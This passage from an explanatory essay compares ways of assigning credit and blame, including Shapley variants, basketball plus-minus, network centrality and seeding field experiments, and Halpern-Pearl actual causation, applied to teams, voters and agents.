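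These methods also apply to teams if we replace features with what each agent did. Suppose a planner's plan determines what a coder writes. The plan then corresponds to the season, and the code to the temperature. Marginal values give the planner no credit, because only the code affects the result directly. Causal values give the planner half of the credit, and asymmetric values give the planner all of it.

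Making the job's difficulty a player also clarifies the helper's case. Take an easy job that W did with H. The average success rate is 0.60 over all jobs, 0.78 over jobs with H, 0.90 over easy jobs, and 0.90 over easy jobs with H. With conditional values, H gets 0.09 of the 0.30 above the overall average, and the job's easiness gets 0.21. If we put difficulty first, because the manager looks at it before deciding where to send H, H gets 0. Without a record of difficulty, no ordering of W and H gives this answer.

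### When is observation enough?

The methods so far explain a program's predictions. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, instead measure contributions to a real outcome Y, such as whether a job succeeded. In their do-Shapley values, a coalition's worth is the average outcome when someone sets the variables in S to the values they had in the case at hand:

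v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

Statisticians call an effect identifiable if it can be worked out from the data and what is known about the causes, without carrying out these interventions. The helper's effect is identifiable if the log records difficulty and nothing else influences both where H goes and whether the job succeeds. It isn't identifiable if the log omits difficulty, as the example of the two teams with the same log shows.

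*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) sets out the usual assumptions. The analyst needs a correct diagram of which variables affect which, but not the formulas that connect them. Hidden confounders are allowed as long as the worth of every coalition remains identifiable. Every combination of values must also have some chance of occurring. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) proves that it is enough to identify the effects of setting each variable on its own, which for ten variables reduces the number of effects from 1,023 to 10.

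The methods therefore demand quite different amounts of knowledge:

| Method | What the analyst has to know about causes |
| --- | --- |
| Conditional | Nothing, but the values then describe associations |
| Marginal | What goes into the program |
| Asymmetric | At least part of the causal order |
| Causal | The causal order, and which features have a hidden common cause |
| do-Shapley | A diagram of how the variables and the real outcome affect one another |

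Users of the software described in *shapr* (2025) must supply the causal order and, for causal Shapley values, specify which groups of features are confounded. The software can't check either input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey methods for explaining single predictions. They conclude that most of these methods measure associations, and that the results can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that hold even less often.

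Do-Shapley values can mislead when applied to agents instead of features, because a variable outside the coalition does whatever it usually does rather than being absent. W usually works on every job, so setting W to be present changes nothing, and W's do-Shapley value is 0 even though every job would fail without W. To get 0.60 for W, we have to define v(S) as the success rate when the members of S take part and everyone else stays away. The log contains no job without W, so we can't calculate that value from the log. We know it only because the example stipulates that nothing succeeds without W.

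### Basketball players who share the court

Basketball coaches choose line-ups to win games, and analysts have to rate players from the results. The simplest rating is plus-minus, the points a team scores minus the points it concedes while a given player is on the court. An ordinary player who usually plays beside a star will have a good plus-minus, much as H did well by going to easy jobs.

Adjusted plus-minus tries to correct for this. Analysts divide each game into stretches during which the same ten players are on the court, and look for the ratings that best fit a whole season of such stretches:

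home team's margin = home advantage + sum of the home players' ratings − sum of the visitors' ratings + error

The margin is usually given per 100 possessions so that long and short stretches can be compared. If the star's team does just as well when the ordinary player is on the bench, the formula assigns the credit to the star.

This method relies on players sometimes being apart. Suppose K and L play 1,000 minutes together and only 10 minutes apart, and their team gains 8 more points per 100 possessions with them than it would with two average players. We can then tell that their ratings add up to about 8, but ratings of 8 and 0 fit the data nearly as well as 4 and 4. Researchers who study strokes have the same difficulty with brain regions that share an artery. Many analysts add a penalty on the squares of the ratings, which favours 4 and 4 because 4² + 4² is less than 8² + 0². An even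 split is a sensible guess when we can't separate two players' effects, but it isn't evidence that they are equally good.

Other assumptions are harder to see in the formula. It adds up the players' ratings, so it can't account for two players who do the same job and get in each other's way. It also omits reasons for a substitution that themselves affect the score. For example, a coach may bring on the reserves when the game is already won and everybody has stopped trying. Adjusting for who else is on the court doesn't remove the effect of that situation on the score.

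A team always has five players on the court, so the data don't show what would happen with four. Adding 10 points to every player's rating wouldn't change the fit, because the extra 50 points for each side would cancel out. Analysts therefore set the average rating at zero, and a player's rating estimates what the team gains by using that player instead of an average one. That is usually the comparison a coach or general manager wants.

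### Dividing up a formula on Bluesky

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) wanted to know who drives the discussion of a topic, and whether studies of small groups give the right answer. In *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems*, they used 14 days of public activity in April 2026 to calculate contributions for 1,671,587 users of the social network Bluesky, compared with the few hundred players in a basketball season.

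Ordinary Shapley values are out of the question for so many players, so they used a version that Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974 for crowds in which no single member matters much. If people join a huge crowd in random order, the group that is there before you arrive will almost certainly look like a smaller copy of the whole. Instead of averaging over orders, we can therefore fade everyone in together, from 0 to 100 per cent, and credit each person with the part of the growth that comes from them:

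φᵢ = ∫₀¹ zᵢ × (∂v/∂zᵢ) dτ

Here zᵢ is a number describing what person i did, and τ runs from 0 to 1. The derivative measures how fast the result grows as person i's number increases, when everyone is at a fraction τ of their full level. If two people work 2 and 3 hours and the result is the product of their hours, 2 × 3 = 6, each is credited with 3.

The result that Tang and colleagues divided is a measure they call heat. They gave each user three numbers: the logarithm of one plus their followers, of one plus their posts on the topic, and of one plus the replies to those posts. They then averaged each number over all users and combined the averages:

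heat = log(1 + average reach × average activity × average replies)

For this formula the integral has a simple answer. The three averages play identical roles, so each receives a third of the heat. Each third goes to users in proportion to their own numbers:

φᵢ = heat × 1/3 × (i's share of total reach + i's share of total activity + i's share of total replies)

A laptop-class processor can calculate each user's credit in about 9 milliseconds. On a technology topic called Mythos, the 1 per cent of users with the most followers got 3.7 per cent of the credit, the next 9 per cent got 19.9 per cent, and the remaining 90 per cent got 76.4 per cent. On the other four topics, which ranged from tariffs to wrestling, the top 1 per cent got between 1.8 and 6.5 per cent.

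Much of this result follows from the formula, so it doesn't by itself show that ordinary users drive online discussion. Because the formula uses the logarithm of follower counts, someone with a million followers has only three times the reach of someone with 99. A third of the credit depends on followers and goes to everyone who has any, although only about 5,000 to 10,000 users were active on any one topic. Roughly 28 of the 76 points that went to the bottom 90 per cent were for having followers, and nearly all of those 28 went to people who had posted nothing about the topic.

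The credit doesn't even predict how the formula's value for heat would change if a user left. The calculation treats an absent user as one whose numbers are all zero but who still counts in the averages. Removing a silent user from the data would raise average activity and average replies, and heat would go up unless that user had more than about three times the average reach. A silent user can therefore have positive credit for heat although heat would be higher without them.

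Tang and colleagues then took samples of 100 from the 5 per cent of users who were most visible, to imitate how small studies tend to choose their participants. The table gives the percentage of the credit on the Mythos topic under three of their formulas:

| Result to divide | All users: top 1% | All users: bottom 90% | Biased sample: top 1% | Biased sample: bottom 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
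| Heat | 3.7 | 76.4 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Average of the three numbers added together | 2.1 | 82.7 | 22.5 | 4.2 |
| Variance of the three numbers added together | 9.7 | 48.1 | 78.3 | 0.9 |

They summarise this by saying that the biased sample gives almost all the credit to a few accounts with many followers. That describes the variance fairly well but not heat, where more than half of the credit still went to the bottom 90 per cent. The top 1 per cent made up about 19 or 20 of the 100 users in such a sample but accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the heat.

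Random samples of 100 users didn't reproduce the full result either. They gave the top 1 per cent just 0.8 per cent of the heat, probably because such a sample often includes nobody who posted on the topic.

The study is right that, unless the result is a simple average over agents, no single correction factor is certain to convert shares in a sample into shares in the whole population. Suppose three agents have the numbers 1, 1 and 2, and the result is the sum of the products of each pair. Their shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. If we study only the first and third agents, each gets 50 per cent, so the first agent's share has to shrink by more than the third's to match the whole population.

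Including everybody solves the sampling problem but doesn't establish causes. Tang and colleagues chose a formula and divided its value exactly, without silencing any Bluesky users or hiding anyone's posts to see whether the conversation would cool. Their 3.7 per cent therefore describes that formula and the data. We would need an experiment, or at least a good account of who influences whom, to say how the top 1 per cent affect a discussion.

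### Replaying the same game

When a team works in a simulator, researchers can turn a record into an experiment by running the same job again without H. This keeps the job's difficulty the same, even if nobody knows how to measure it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* applies this idea to the individual actions of an agent that learns by trial and error, to tell skill from luck.

Its main test is a game of 100 steps in which the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action decides whether the agent wins. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides, and nothing the agent does afterwards matters. A win looks the same in the record on both branches, so a learner that rewards whatever came before a win will also reward pointless final moves on the luck branch.

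The method takes one recorded game and replaces some of the actions with a baseline player's. It then replays the game, reusing the recorded random outcomes wherever the situation and action both match the record, and drawing new ones elsewhere. The worth of a set of actions is the actual reward minus the reward in the replay without them, and each action's credit is its Shapley value. Replacing the final action on the luck branch doesn't change the coin's result, so that action gets no credit.

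When the rewards contained no extra noise, several existing methods learned the game as well as the new method or better. With a lot of noise added to every reward, the new method beat all of them, because most of the noise is the same in the original game and the replay and cancels out. The method needs at least one additional simulated game for every recorded one, so a company that has only last year's logs can't use it.

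The choice of baseline player affects the credit each step gets as much as the choice of any other removal protocol. In another game, an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline player moves at random, the credit is spread almost evenly, because nearly every step has to be right. If the baseline player takes the shortest route but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because that player would have taken them anyway. Most of the credit then goes to picking up the key, unlocking the door, and the detours in the first room that the baseline player would not have made.

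## Do the most central members have the largest effects?

The most central members sometimes have the largest effects, but it depends on what someone does to them and how effects spread through the network. According to *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), researchers introduce more than forty new centrality measures each year, but only a limited number have been systematically validated.

### Simulations with known causes

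In a simulation, researchers decide what causes what, so they can compare a variable's centrality with its true effect. Dablander and Hinne generated random diagrams of 10 to 50 variables, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. They used four types of diagram and nine densities of arrows, and repeated each combination 500 times. For each diagram, they simulated 5,000 observations and estimated a network of associations from these alone, as psychologists do with symptoms. They calculated five centrality scores for every variable in the network and compared them with the variable's true effect, which they measured by cutting all its outgoing arrows and calculating how much the system changed.

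The average rank correlation between centrality and causal effect was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. In diagrams with 30 or more variables, the correlation fell as the arrows became denser, and eventually turned negative. In most cases, the most central node was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to have the largest effect. With 5,000 observations, small samples can't be the main reason for these weak results.

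One reason is that a network of associations has no arrows, so a variable with ten causes and no effects can have as many links as one with ten effects and no causes. Another is that such a network contains links between variables that don't affect each other. In the earlier example, worry and back pain each cause insomnia. Suppose neither affects the other. If two patients sleep equally badly, the one who worries less probably has more back pain. Worry and back pain are therefore negatively associated once a researcher controls for insomnia, and the network links them.

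Suppose worry and back pain have the same variance, and insomnia is their sum plus a random part that also has that variance. The partial correlation is 0.71 between insomnia and each of its causes, and −0.5 between the two causes. The absolute partial correlations add up to 1.41 for insomnia and 1.21 for each of the other two. Insomnia ranks first, although it is the only one with no effect on the others.

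Eigenvector centrality was an exception. In the larger diagrams, its correlation with causal effect rose as the arrows became denser, and the variable it ranked highest was the most influential one more often than expected by chance. Dablander and Hinne suspect that this is because a node's score depends on its neighbours' scores. Variables at the end of a causal chain get inflated scores, which in turn raise the scores of the variables that cause them.

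This success depended on the strength of the effects, however. In the main simulations the effects averaged 0.3, so most were positive. When they averaged zero, eigenvector centrality's correlation no longer rose steeply, and the other measures' correlations fell markedly only in networks of about 80 variables. Dablander and Hinne consider the positive average more realistic, but a clinician would need to know whether it holds for a given set of symptoms before using eigenvector centrality to choose which one to treat.

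### Nudging a hub

Those diagrams contained no feedback, but worry and insomnia probably cause each other. *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features* (van Elteren, Quax and Sloot, 2022) studied systems in which influence goes both ways, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each node points up or down and tends to turn the way most of its neighbours point, with some randomness. The researchers changed one node's probability of pointing up and measured the effect on the rest of the network. Centrality was a poor guide to which node had the largest effect, both in artificial networks and in a real one.

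A well-connected node can be hard to change because its neighbours keep it in its current state. Suppose a node points up with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down. If all of its neighbours point up, the probability is 73 per cent for a node with one neighbour and 99.8 per cent for a node with six. A nudge as strong as one neighbour pointing down lowers the first probability to 50 per cent, but the second only to 99.3 per cent. The node with six neighbours can influence more nodes, but the nudge hardly changes it and so has little effect on them.

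Forcing the hub to point down is different, because this directly affects all six neighbours. In an earlier version of the study, *The dynamic importance of nodes is poorly predicted by static topological features* (2019), centrality predicted the effects of strong interventions better than those of gentle ones, though the networks had only 10 to 12 nodes. The best target for a therapy that slightly improves a symptom may therefore differ from the best target for one that eliminates it.

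*The diminishing role of hubs in dynamical processes on complex networks* (2011) found something similar in simulations of 6,000 nodes, which measured how long it takes for all trace of one node's state to disappear from the network. Traces of the biggest hubs' states disappeared sooner than those of moderately connected nodes.

Van Elteren and colleagues propose a different measure, integrated mutual information, which adds up over time how much a node's state reveals about the state of the whole system. It accurately identified the most influential node from records of the undisturbed simulation. In the helper's case, no method could have worked out the helper's effect from a log that omitted job difficulty. The two results are compatible because the simulations had no hidden confounder. Their records covered every node, and nothing outside the network influenced the nodes.

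### Friends who are alike

Records of real social networks nearly always leave out confounders. People tend to befriend others like them, which sociologists call homophily, and the resulting similarity between friends can look just like influence.

Suppose half the people in a town are sporty, and 90 per cent of each person's friends are of the same type as that person. Nobody influences anyone else's purchases, but 80 per cent of sporty people buy a new running watch, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A buyer's friend has a 64 per cent chance of owning the watch, and a non-buyer's friend has a 36 per cent chance. If sporty people also have more friends, a company may conclude from its sales records that its most popular customers are persuading everyone else.

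We could correct for this if we knew who was sporty, but friends may be alike in ways that nobody has recorded. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured. The injuries also make both gain weight, so the weight gain seems to spread from one to the other. Friends often share surroundings too, so a cheap new restaurant could affect them all.

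Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that we generally can't separate homophily, influence and the effects of people's own traits without strong assumptions. They give simple examples in which asymmetries in one-sided friendships don't identify a causal effect. Such asymmetries seem to be evidence of influence because similarity is mutual, so it shouldn't make Ann's behaviour follow Bea's more closely than Bea's follows Ann's just because Ann names Bea as a friend and Bea doesn't name Ann. Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. If people copy their friends, and friends share some trait, a choice can become correlated with the trait even if the trait has no effect on it.

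Hubs are especially hard to study in this way. *Causal inference for social network data* (2017) notes that if one leader influences everybody in a city, it may be impossible to separate the leader's influence from everything else happening in the city at the time. The city has no residents outside the leader's influence to serve as a comparison group.

### Asking villagers who spreads news

Experimenters avoid much of this confounding by randomly assigning communities to treatments. In a seeding experiment, they give information or a product to a few people, called seeds, and measure how far it spreads.

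Banerjee and colleagues ran two such experiments in India. Mapping a village's network takes a lot of interviews, so they asked some villagers instead whom to tell if they wanted news to reach everyone. They tested the answers in 213 villages in Karnataka, where they told three or five households per village about a free raffle. Anyone who rang a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone, and one person's prize didn't reduce anyone else's chances. In a third of the villages, the households they told were chosen at random. In another third they told respected elders, and in the rest they told people whom other villagers had nominated as good at spreading news.

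The villages with random seeds produced 8.1 calls on average, those with elders 6.9, and those with nominees 11.7. After adjusting for differences such as the number of seeds, the advantage of nominees over random seeds was 3.7 calls, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). But some of the random seeds were also nominees. When Banerjee and colleagues compared villages by whether the seeds included a nominee, those with at least one produced 3.8 more calls than those with none, or 65 per cent more, and the evidence was stronger (p = 0.04).

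The other experiment, in 521 villages in Haryana, was about vaccinating children. Every month for a year, six seeds per village received a text message and a phone call reminding them to tell people about the next vaccination camp. An average of 18.1 children got at least one vaccine at each monthly camp in villages with random seeds, compared with 23 in villages with nominated seeds. That is 27 per cent more, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as 22 per cent. The evidence for a difference was moderately strong (p = 0.05).

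In other villages, Banerjee and colleagues asked for people whom villagers trusted, or who were both trusted and good at spreading news. These seeds brought in 1.8 and 2.4 more children, respectively, than random seeds did. The estimates were too imprecise to tell whether either group did better than random seeds or worse than people nominated only for spreading news.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that villagers can make good nominations even though they often don't know who their neighbours' friends are, because if they keep count of whose news reaches them, those counts will in time match the ranking by diffusion centrality. In 33 Karnataka villages whose networks had been mapped, nominees had higher diffusion centrality than other people, even after the researchers controlled for how many contacts they had and whether they were local leaders. Fewer than 13 per cent of people nominated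 someone they were directly linked to.

### When hearing it once is not enough

People may ring a free number after hearing about it from one neighbour, but may want to hear from several before they change how they farm. Something spreads by simple contagion if one contact is enough, and by complex contagion if it takes more than one. The best seeds can be quite different in the two cases.

Take the five colleagues again, where P, Q and R form a triangle, R is linked to S, and S to T. R and S rank first and second by closeness, betweenness and PageRank. Suppose we inform two people and let the news spread as far as it can:

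| Seeds | People informed if one contact is enough | People informed if it takes two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R and S | 5 | 2 |
| P and T | 5 | 2 |
| P and R | 5 | 3 |
| P and S | 5 | 4 |

With simple contagion, every pair eventually reaches everyone, but with complex contagion the two most central people reach nobody else because they have no contact in common. By contrast, P and S can convince R, because both talk to R, and P and R can then convince Q.

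Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, used a model of this kind to choose seeds in 200 villages in Malawi. The innovation was pit planting, which means growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised the yields of farmers who received training by an estimated 44 per cent, but hardly anyone in the area used it. Government advisers, called extension agents, trained two farmers in every village. In 50 villages the agents chose the farmers themselves. In the others, a computer chose the pair that would spread the method furthest under one of three assumptions: that one contact is enough, that it takes about two, or that it takes about two and people who live close together know each other. The third assumption makes it possible to choose farmers without a map of the network.

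The table shows third-year results for 141 of the villages. It leaves out the trained farmers, and the percentages for the computer's choices are adjusted for differences between the villages.

| Who the two seeds were | Their average eigenvector centrality | Villages where anyone else adopted | Farmers who adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agents' choice | 0.21 and 0.13 | 54% | 7.5% |
| Best pair if one contact is enough | 0.27 and 0.07 | 73% | 8.1% |
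| Best pair if it takes two | 0.28 and 0.19 | 85% | 11.1% |
| Best pair if it takes two, judging links by distance | 0.15 and 0.10 | 73% | 8.8% |

Villages with two highly central seeds did best, and pit planting was much less likely to die out there than in villages where the agents chose the seeds. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, as could the gap between 85 and 73 per cent. Centrality can't be the whole explanation, because the seeds chosen by distance were less central than the agents' choices, yet more of their villages had at least one adopter. Perhaps two farmers who live close together have friends in common, who hear about pit planting from both.

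Beaman and colleagues also have more direct evidence that hearing from two people matters. In every village, the computer had selected a pair of farmers under each rule, but the agents trained only one pair. The researchers could therefore compare farmers who knew both members of a trained pair with farmers who knew both members of an untrained pair. In the first year, knowing one trained farmer raised the chance of having heard of pit planting by 0.2 percentage points, while knowing two raised it by 8.4 points. In the second year, knowing one raised adoption by 1.2 points and knowing two raised it by 3.9, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. By the third year, neither had a clear effect on adoption.

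The results across villages also fit complex contagion better. In simulations where farmers needed only one contact, at least 85 per cent of villages had some adoption by the second year, whoever the seeds were. In reality, only 42 per cent of the villages with the agents' seeds had any. Simulations where farmers needed two contacts came much closer, with no adoption in more than half of these villages.

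This may also explain why different centrality measures succeed in different places. When a microfinance lender told certain villagers about its loans in an earlier Indian study, take-up was related to those villagers' diffusion and eigenvector centrality but not to their number of contacts. The assumptions behind diffusion centrality describe talk about a loan reasonably well. Because the measure counts repeated hearings, it may also do fairly well when people need to hear something more than once. We have much less reason to expect any of these measures to find the best target in a network of symptoms, whose links are only correlations.

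### A few more random seeds

Even if central seeds are better, finding them may not be worth the effort. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) compared the best possible seeds with a slightly larger number of random ones. In their model, each person who hears the news has one chance to tell each contact, and succeeds with a fixed probability. They found that across a broad range of random networks, either a few extra random seeds spread the news further than the best seeds do, or even the best seeds don't spread it far.

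To see why, imagine a hub with 100 contacts who know nobody else, and suppose that each attempt to pass on the news works half the time. If we tell the hub, an average of 51 people will know, including the hub. If we tell one of the contacts at random, the average is about 26, because half the time the hub never hears. But if we tell six of the contacts, the hub is almost certain to hear from at least one of them, and the average is 53. A hub has many contacts by definition, so people chosen at random will often include some of them.

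In a 2018 draft, Akbarpour and colleagues compared random seeds with central ones on real networks. In simulations based on Indian villages, 11 random seeds did nearly as well as 10 central ones. Among Chinese rice farmers, 6 random seeds nearly matched 5 central ones, even when the news had only two periods to spread. They cite an estimate that mapping the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

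They also acknowledge that random seeding does badly when people need to hear from several contacts, so the Malawi results don't contradict their argument. Beaman and colleagues considered whether the farmers talked too little for random seeds to work, and concluded that the farmers talked enough. In the third year, 19 per cent of the farmers they asked reported discussing pit planting with a trained seed.

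Banerjee and colleagues argue that their Haryana experiment counts against relying on more seeds. In some villages, the project sent text reminders to a third or two thirds of the families who had already brought a child to a camp. The reminders went to an average of 34 or 68 families, far more than six seeds, but had no clear effect on attendance. But this is weak evidence about random seeds. The reminders were about the family's own child, whereas researchers had visited the six seeds, asked them to be ambassadors for the programme, and phoned them every month.

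The Karnataka experiment is a closer comparison, because the number of seeds there was also random. Villages with five seeds did not produce significantly more calls than villages with three, but the number of calls varied so much between villages that the experiment could have missed a useful difference. The argument about cost also matters less when villagers nominate the seeds, since Banerjee and colleagues needed only 17 short interviews per village in Haryana.

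An even simpler method is to pick people at random and then choose one of each person's friends. Popular people are on more lists of friends, so they are more likely to be chosen. Among the five colleagues, this method chooses R 30 per cent of the time and T 10 per cent, compared with 20 per cent each if we pick people directly.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a 2015 trial in Honduras and got mixed results, although Beaman and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that central seeds work better. Friends of random villagers spread the use of multivitamins about 12 per cent further than random villagers did. The villagers with the most ties, who were the most central by degree, did no better than random ones.

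A much larger trial provided 22 months of counselling about the health of mothers and young children in 176 Honduran villages. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plan for the trial. As *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes, the researchers varied the share of households that received counselling, using eight levels from none to all. At each level, they chose the households at random in half of the villages and through friends in the other half. This design allows researchers to estimate how many randomly chosen households would have the same effect as a given number chosen through friends, the comparison that Akbarpour and colleagues recommend. In 2024, Airoldi and Christakis reported that choosing through friends reduced the number of households needed to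 reach a given level of uptake across the village, and that knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, as we might expect if people need more persuasion to act than to learn.

### The person and the position

The experiments show that informing certain people works better than informing others, but they don't show that those people's positions in the network are the reason. The researchers randomly chose which villages would get nominated seeds, but they didn't choose who would be popular, and popular people differ from others in many ways. In Haryana, 46 per cent of the nominees said they interacted with others very often, compared with 26 per cent of the random seeds. The nominees were also richer and better educated, and more of them already knew about the vaccination camps.

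To find out how much of the nominees' success was due to centrality, Banerjee and colleagues went back to Karnataka and mapped the networks of 69 villages that had received random seeds. Villages where at least one seed had high diffusion centrality produced about 5.2 more calls than the rest, and villages where at least one seed was a nominee produced 6.7 more. When they took both into account, the estimate for nominees fell only slightly. Centrality therefore probably explains only part of the nominees' success, though the estimates are imprecise and the maps may have missed some links.

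The researchers left one village out of these comparisons. A seed there put up posters about the raffle, and 106 calls came in. Villagers had correctly nominated this person, who had low diffusion centrality, but no measure of centrality would have predicted the person's success.

To isolate the effect of a position, we would have to put different people in it. This is hard in a village but easy in a team of AI agents, where Lu and colleagues did it by changing the model used for the orchestrator.

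Seeding experiments also don't measure what a central person contributes when nobody intervenes. Take the hub with 100 contacts again, and suppose we choose six seeds. If all six are ordinary contacts, the news reaches 53.3 people on average. If we replace one of them with the hub, it reaches 53.5, so an experimenter would conclude that seeding the hub makes practically no difference. But if the hub were away, the six contacts would have nobody to tell, and the news would reach only them. Seeding the hub adds almost nothing because it would very probably hear the news from a contact and spread it anyway. Since the contacts can reach each other only through the hub, someone who wants to stop a disease from spreading through this network should vaccinate the hub rather than six of its contacts.

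A member who currently contributes nothing can also be the best person to inform. Everyone in a village might listen to a woman who has never heard of the vaccination camps. Attendance wouldn't fall if she moved away, but telling her about the camps could raise it more than telling anyone else.

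## Who is responsible for one particular outcome?

Decisions about whom to inform, improve or remove concern the future, but the client who asks whether A caused the 90 on her report is asking about the past. Both writers turned in drafts, and C picked up A's and reviewed it.

She can't answer her question with the Shapley value. A and B are interchangeable in the table of coalition worths, so they tie at 35. They differ in that C used A's draft, which the table doesn't record. Scoring the team over hundreds of tasks wouldn't help either, because an average contribution doesn't depend on which draft C used this time.

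### The draft that C used

The obvious way to test whether one event caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. A's draft fails this test because the report would still have scored 90 with B's draft.

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, discusses a well-known example of the same problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it, but Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. It seems absurd to conclude that Suzy didn't break it.

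Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with this by applying the but-for test in a changed situation, which they call a contingency. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have shattered only because of Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. The definition has three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. Under some contingency, the outcome depends on the cause. With the cause in place, the outcome must still happen under that contingency, even if we hold some or all of the steps between the two as they actually were.
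3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, such as Suzy sneezing as she threw.

The second half of condition 2 rules out Billy's throw as a cause. If Suzy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while removing Suzy's throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

This works only if the model includes which rock hit the bottle. If it includes only the throws and the shattering, both throws count as causes. Likewise, if the model includes C's choice of draft, A's draft is an actual cause of the 90 and B's is not.

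### Eleven votes

Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. For the 90-point report, A's degree is 1/2, because one change, removing B's draft, is needed before the outcome depends on A's. B's degree is 0, and C's is 1.

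Suppose a committee of eleven passes a proposal by majority vote. If the vote is 11–0, five other members would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1 and each opponent's is 0.

Under majority voting, each of the eleven members has a Shapley value of 1/11 in both cases. If members join a group in random order, the sixth to join turns it from a losing group into a winning one, and each member is equally likely to be sixth. Even the five who voted against the proposal get 1/11, because the calculation uses only the voting rule.

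In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees base their measure of causation on the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A vote meets the test if it belongs to a set of votes actually cast that was enough to pass the proposal but wouldn't have been enough without that vote. An agent's degree of causation is how often it meets the test compared with the others. After an 11–0 vote, any six votes form such a set, so all eleven members meet the test equally often and get 1/11 each. After a 6–5 vote, there is only one such set, and the six members who voted for the proposal get 1/6 each.

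The Shapley value can also take account of the actual votes if we redefine a coalition's worth. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) describes how Meir Friedenberg and Halpern do this. They first work out how far a group is to blame for an outcome, given what its members could have expected, and then use the Shapley value to divide that blame among its members. Suppose for simplicity that everyone knew how the others would vote. A group's blame is then 1 if its members could have defeated the proposal by voting differently, and 0 otherwise. Any six members could have defeated it in an 11–0 vote, and any one supporter could have done so in a 6–5 vote.

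| Measure | Supporter, 11–0 | Supporter, 6–5 | Opponent, 6–5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| But-for test | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of majority voting | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/11 |
| Share of passes on the NESS test | 1/11 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Shapley division of the group's blame | 1/11 | 1/6 | 0 |

The last two measures divide a total of 1 among the members, which is convenient for splitting a fine. They are open to the objection that interacting causes have no real shares. Degrees of responsibility avoid this objection because they aren't shares. After the 6–5 vote, for example, they add up to 6 rather than 1.

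A Shapley division based on what could have gone differently still gives the two writers, A and B, equal shares. Any group that included C or both writers could have prevented the 90, so C gets two thirds and A and B get one sixth each. To give B nothing, we also need to know whose draft C used.

Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility roughly as Chockler and Halpern propose. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, who asked people to assign responsibility to members of groups that had played a triangle-counting game. A version of the Chockler–Halpern measure predicted their answers better than either a simple but-for test or the size of each player's counting error. This supports the measure as a description of ordinary judgements, though those judgements may be mistaken.

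### Blame for a series of decisions

Agents that work together over many steps affect one another's later choices. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider a team that earns less reward than it could have. They take a group's worth to be the extra reward the team would have earned if that group had acted as well as possible while everyone else behaved as before. They then list properties that a method of assigning blame should have. Some come from game theory, including Shapley's axioms of efficiency, symmetry and the null player, applied here to the team's loss. Two are new:

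- An agent that switches to a strategy with a better result for the team, while the others carry on as before, doesn't get more blame.
- Uncertainty about how an agent behaves doesn't increase its blame.

They prove that no method can satisfy those three axioms and also have the first of the new properties. The Shapley value satisfies the axioms, so it can reward an agent for doing worse. An invented example shows how. Two agents can each use an old or a new file format, and the team's reward is:

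| | B uses old | B uses new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A uses old | 4 | 2 |
| A uses new | 2 | 10 |

Suppose A keeps using the old format. If B uses the new one, the team loses 8 of a possible 10 points, and B's Shapley value is 1 point of blame. If B adapts to A and uses the old format too, the team loses only 6 points, but B's blame rises to 3, because A could no longer fix the problem alone and so the two share the blame equally. Training B to minimise its blame would therefore teach it to make the team's result worse.

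Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation where one agent steered across a grid with hazards and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf values, the second agent could get less blame by acting on an incorrect model of the first than by acting on a correct one.

The blame assigned by the Banzhaf value can also add up to more than the loss. In another of their simulations, four agents all make the wrong choice, and at least two would have to change to correct the outcome. Each agent's Banzhaf value is 3/8 of the loss, which totals 1.5 times the loss. Leave-one-out blame is zero for all four, because none of them could have corrected the outcome alone.

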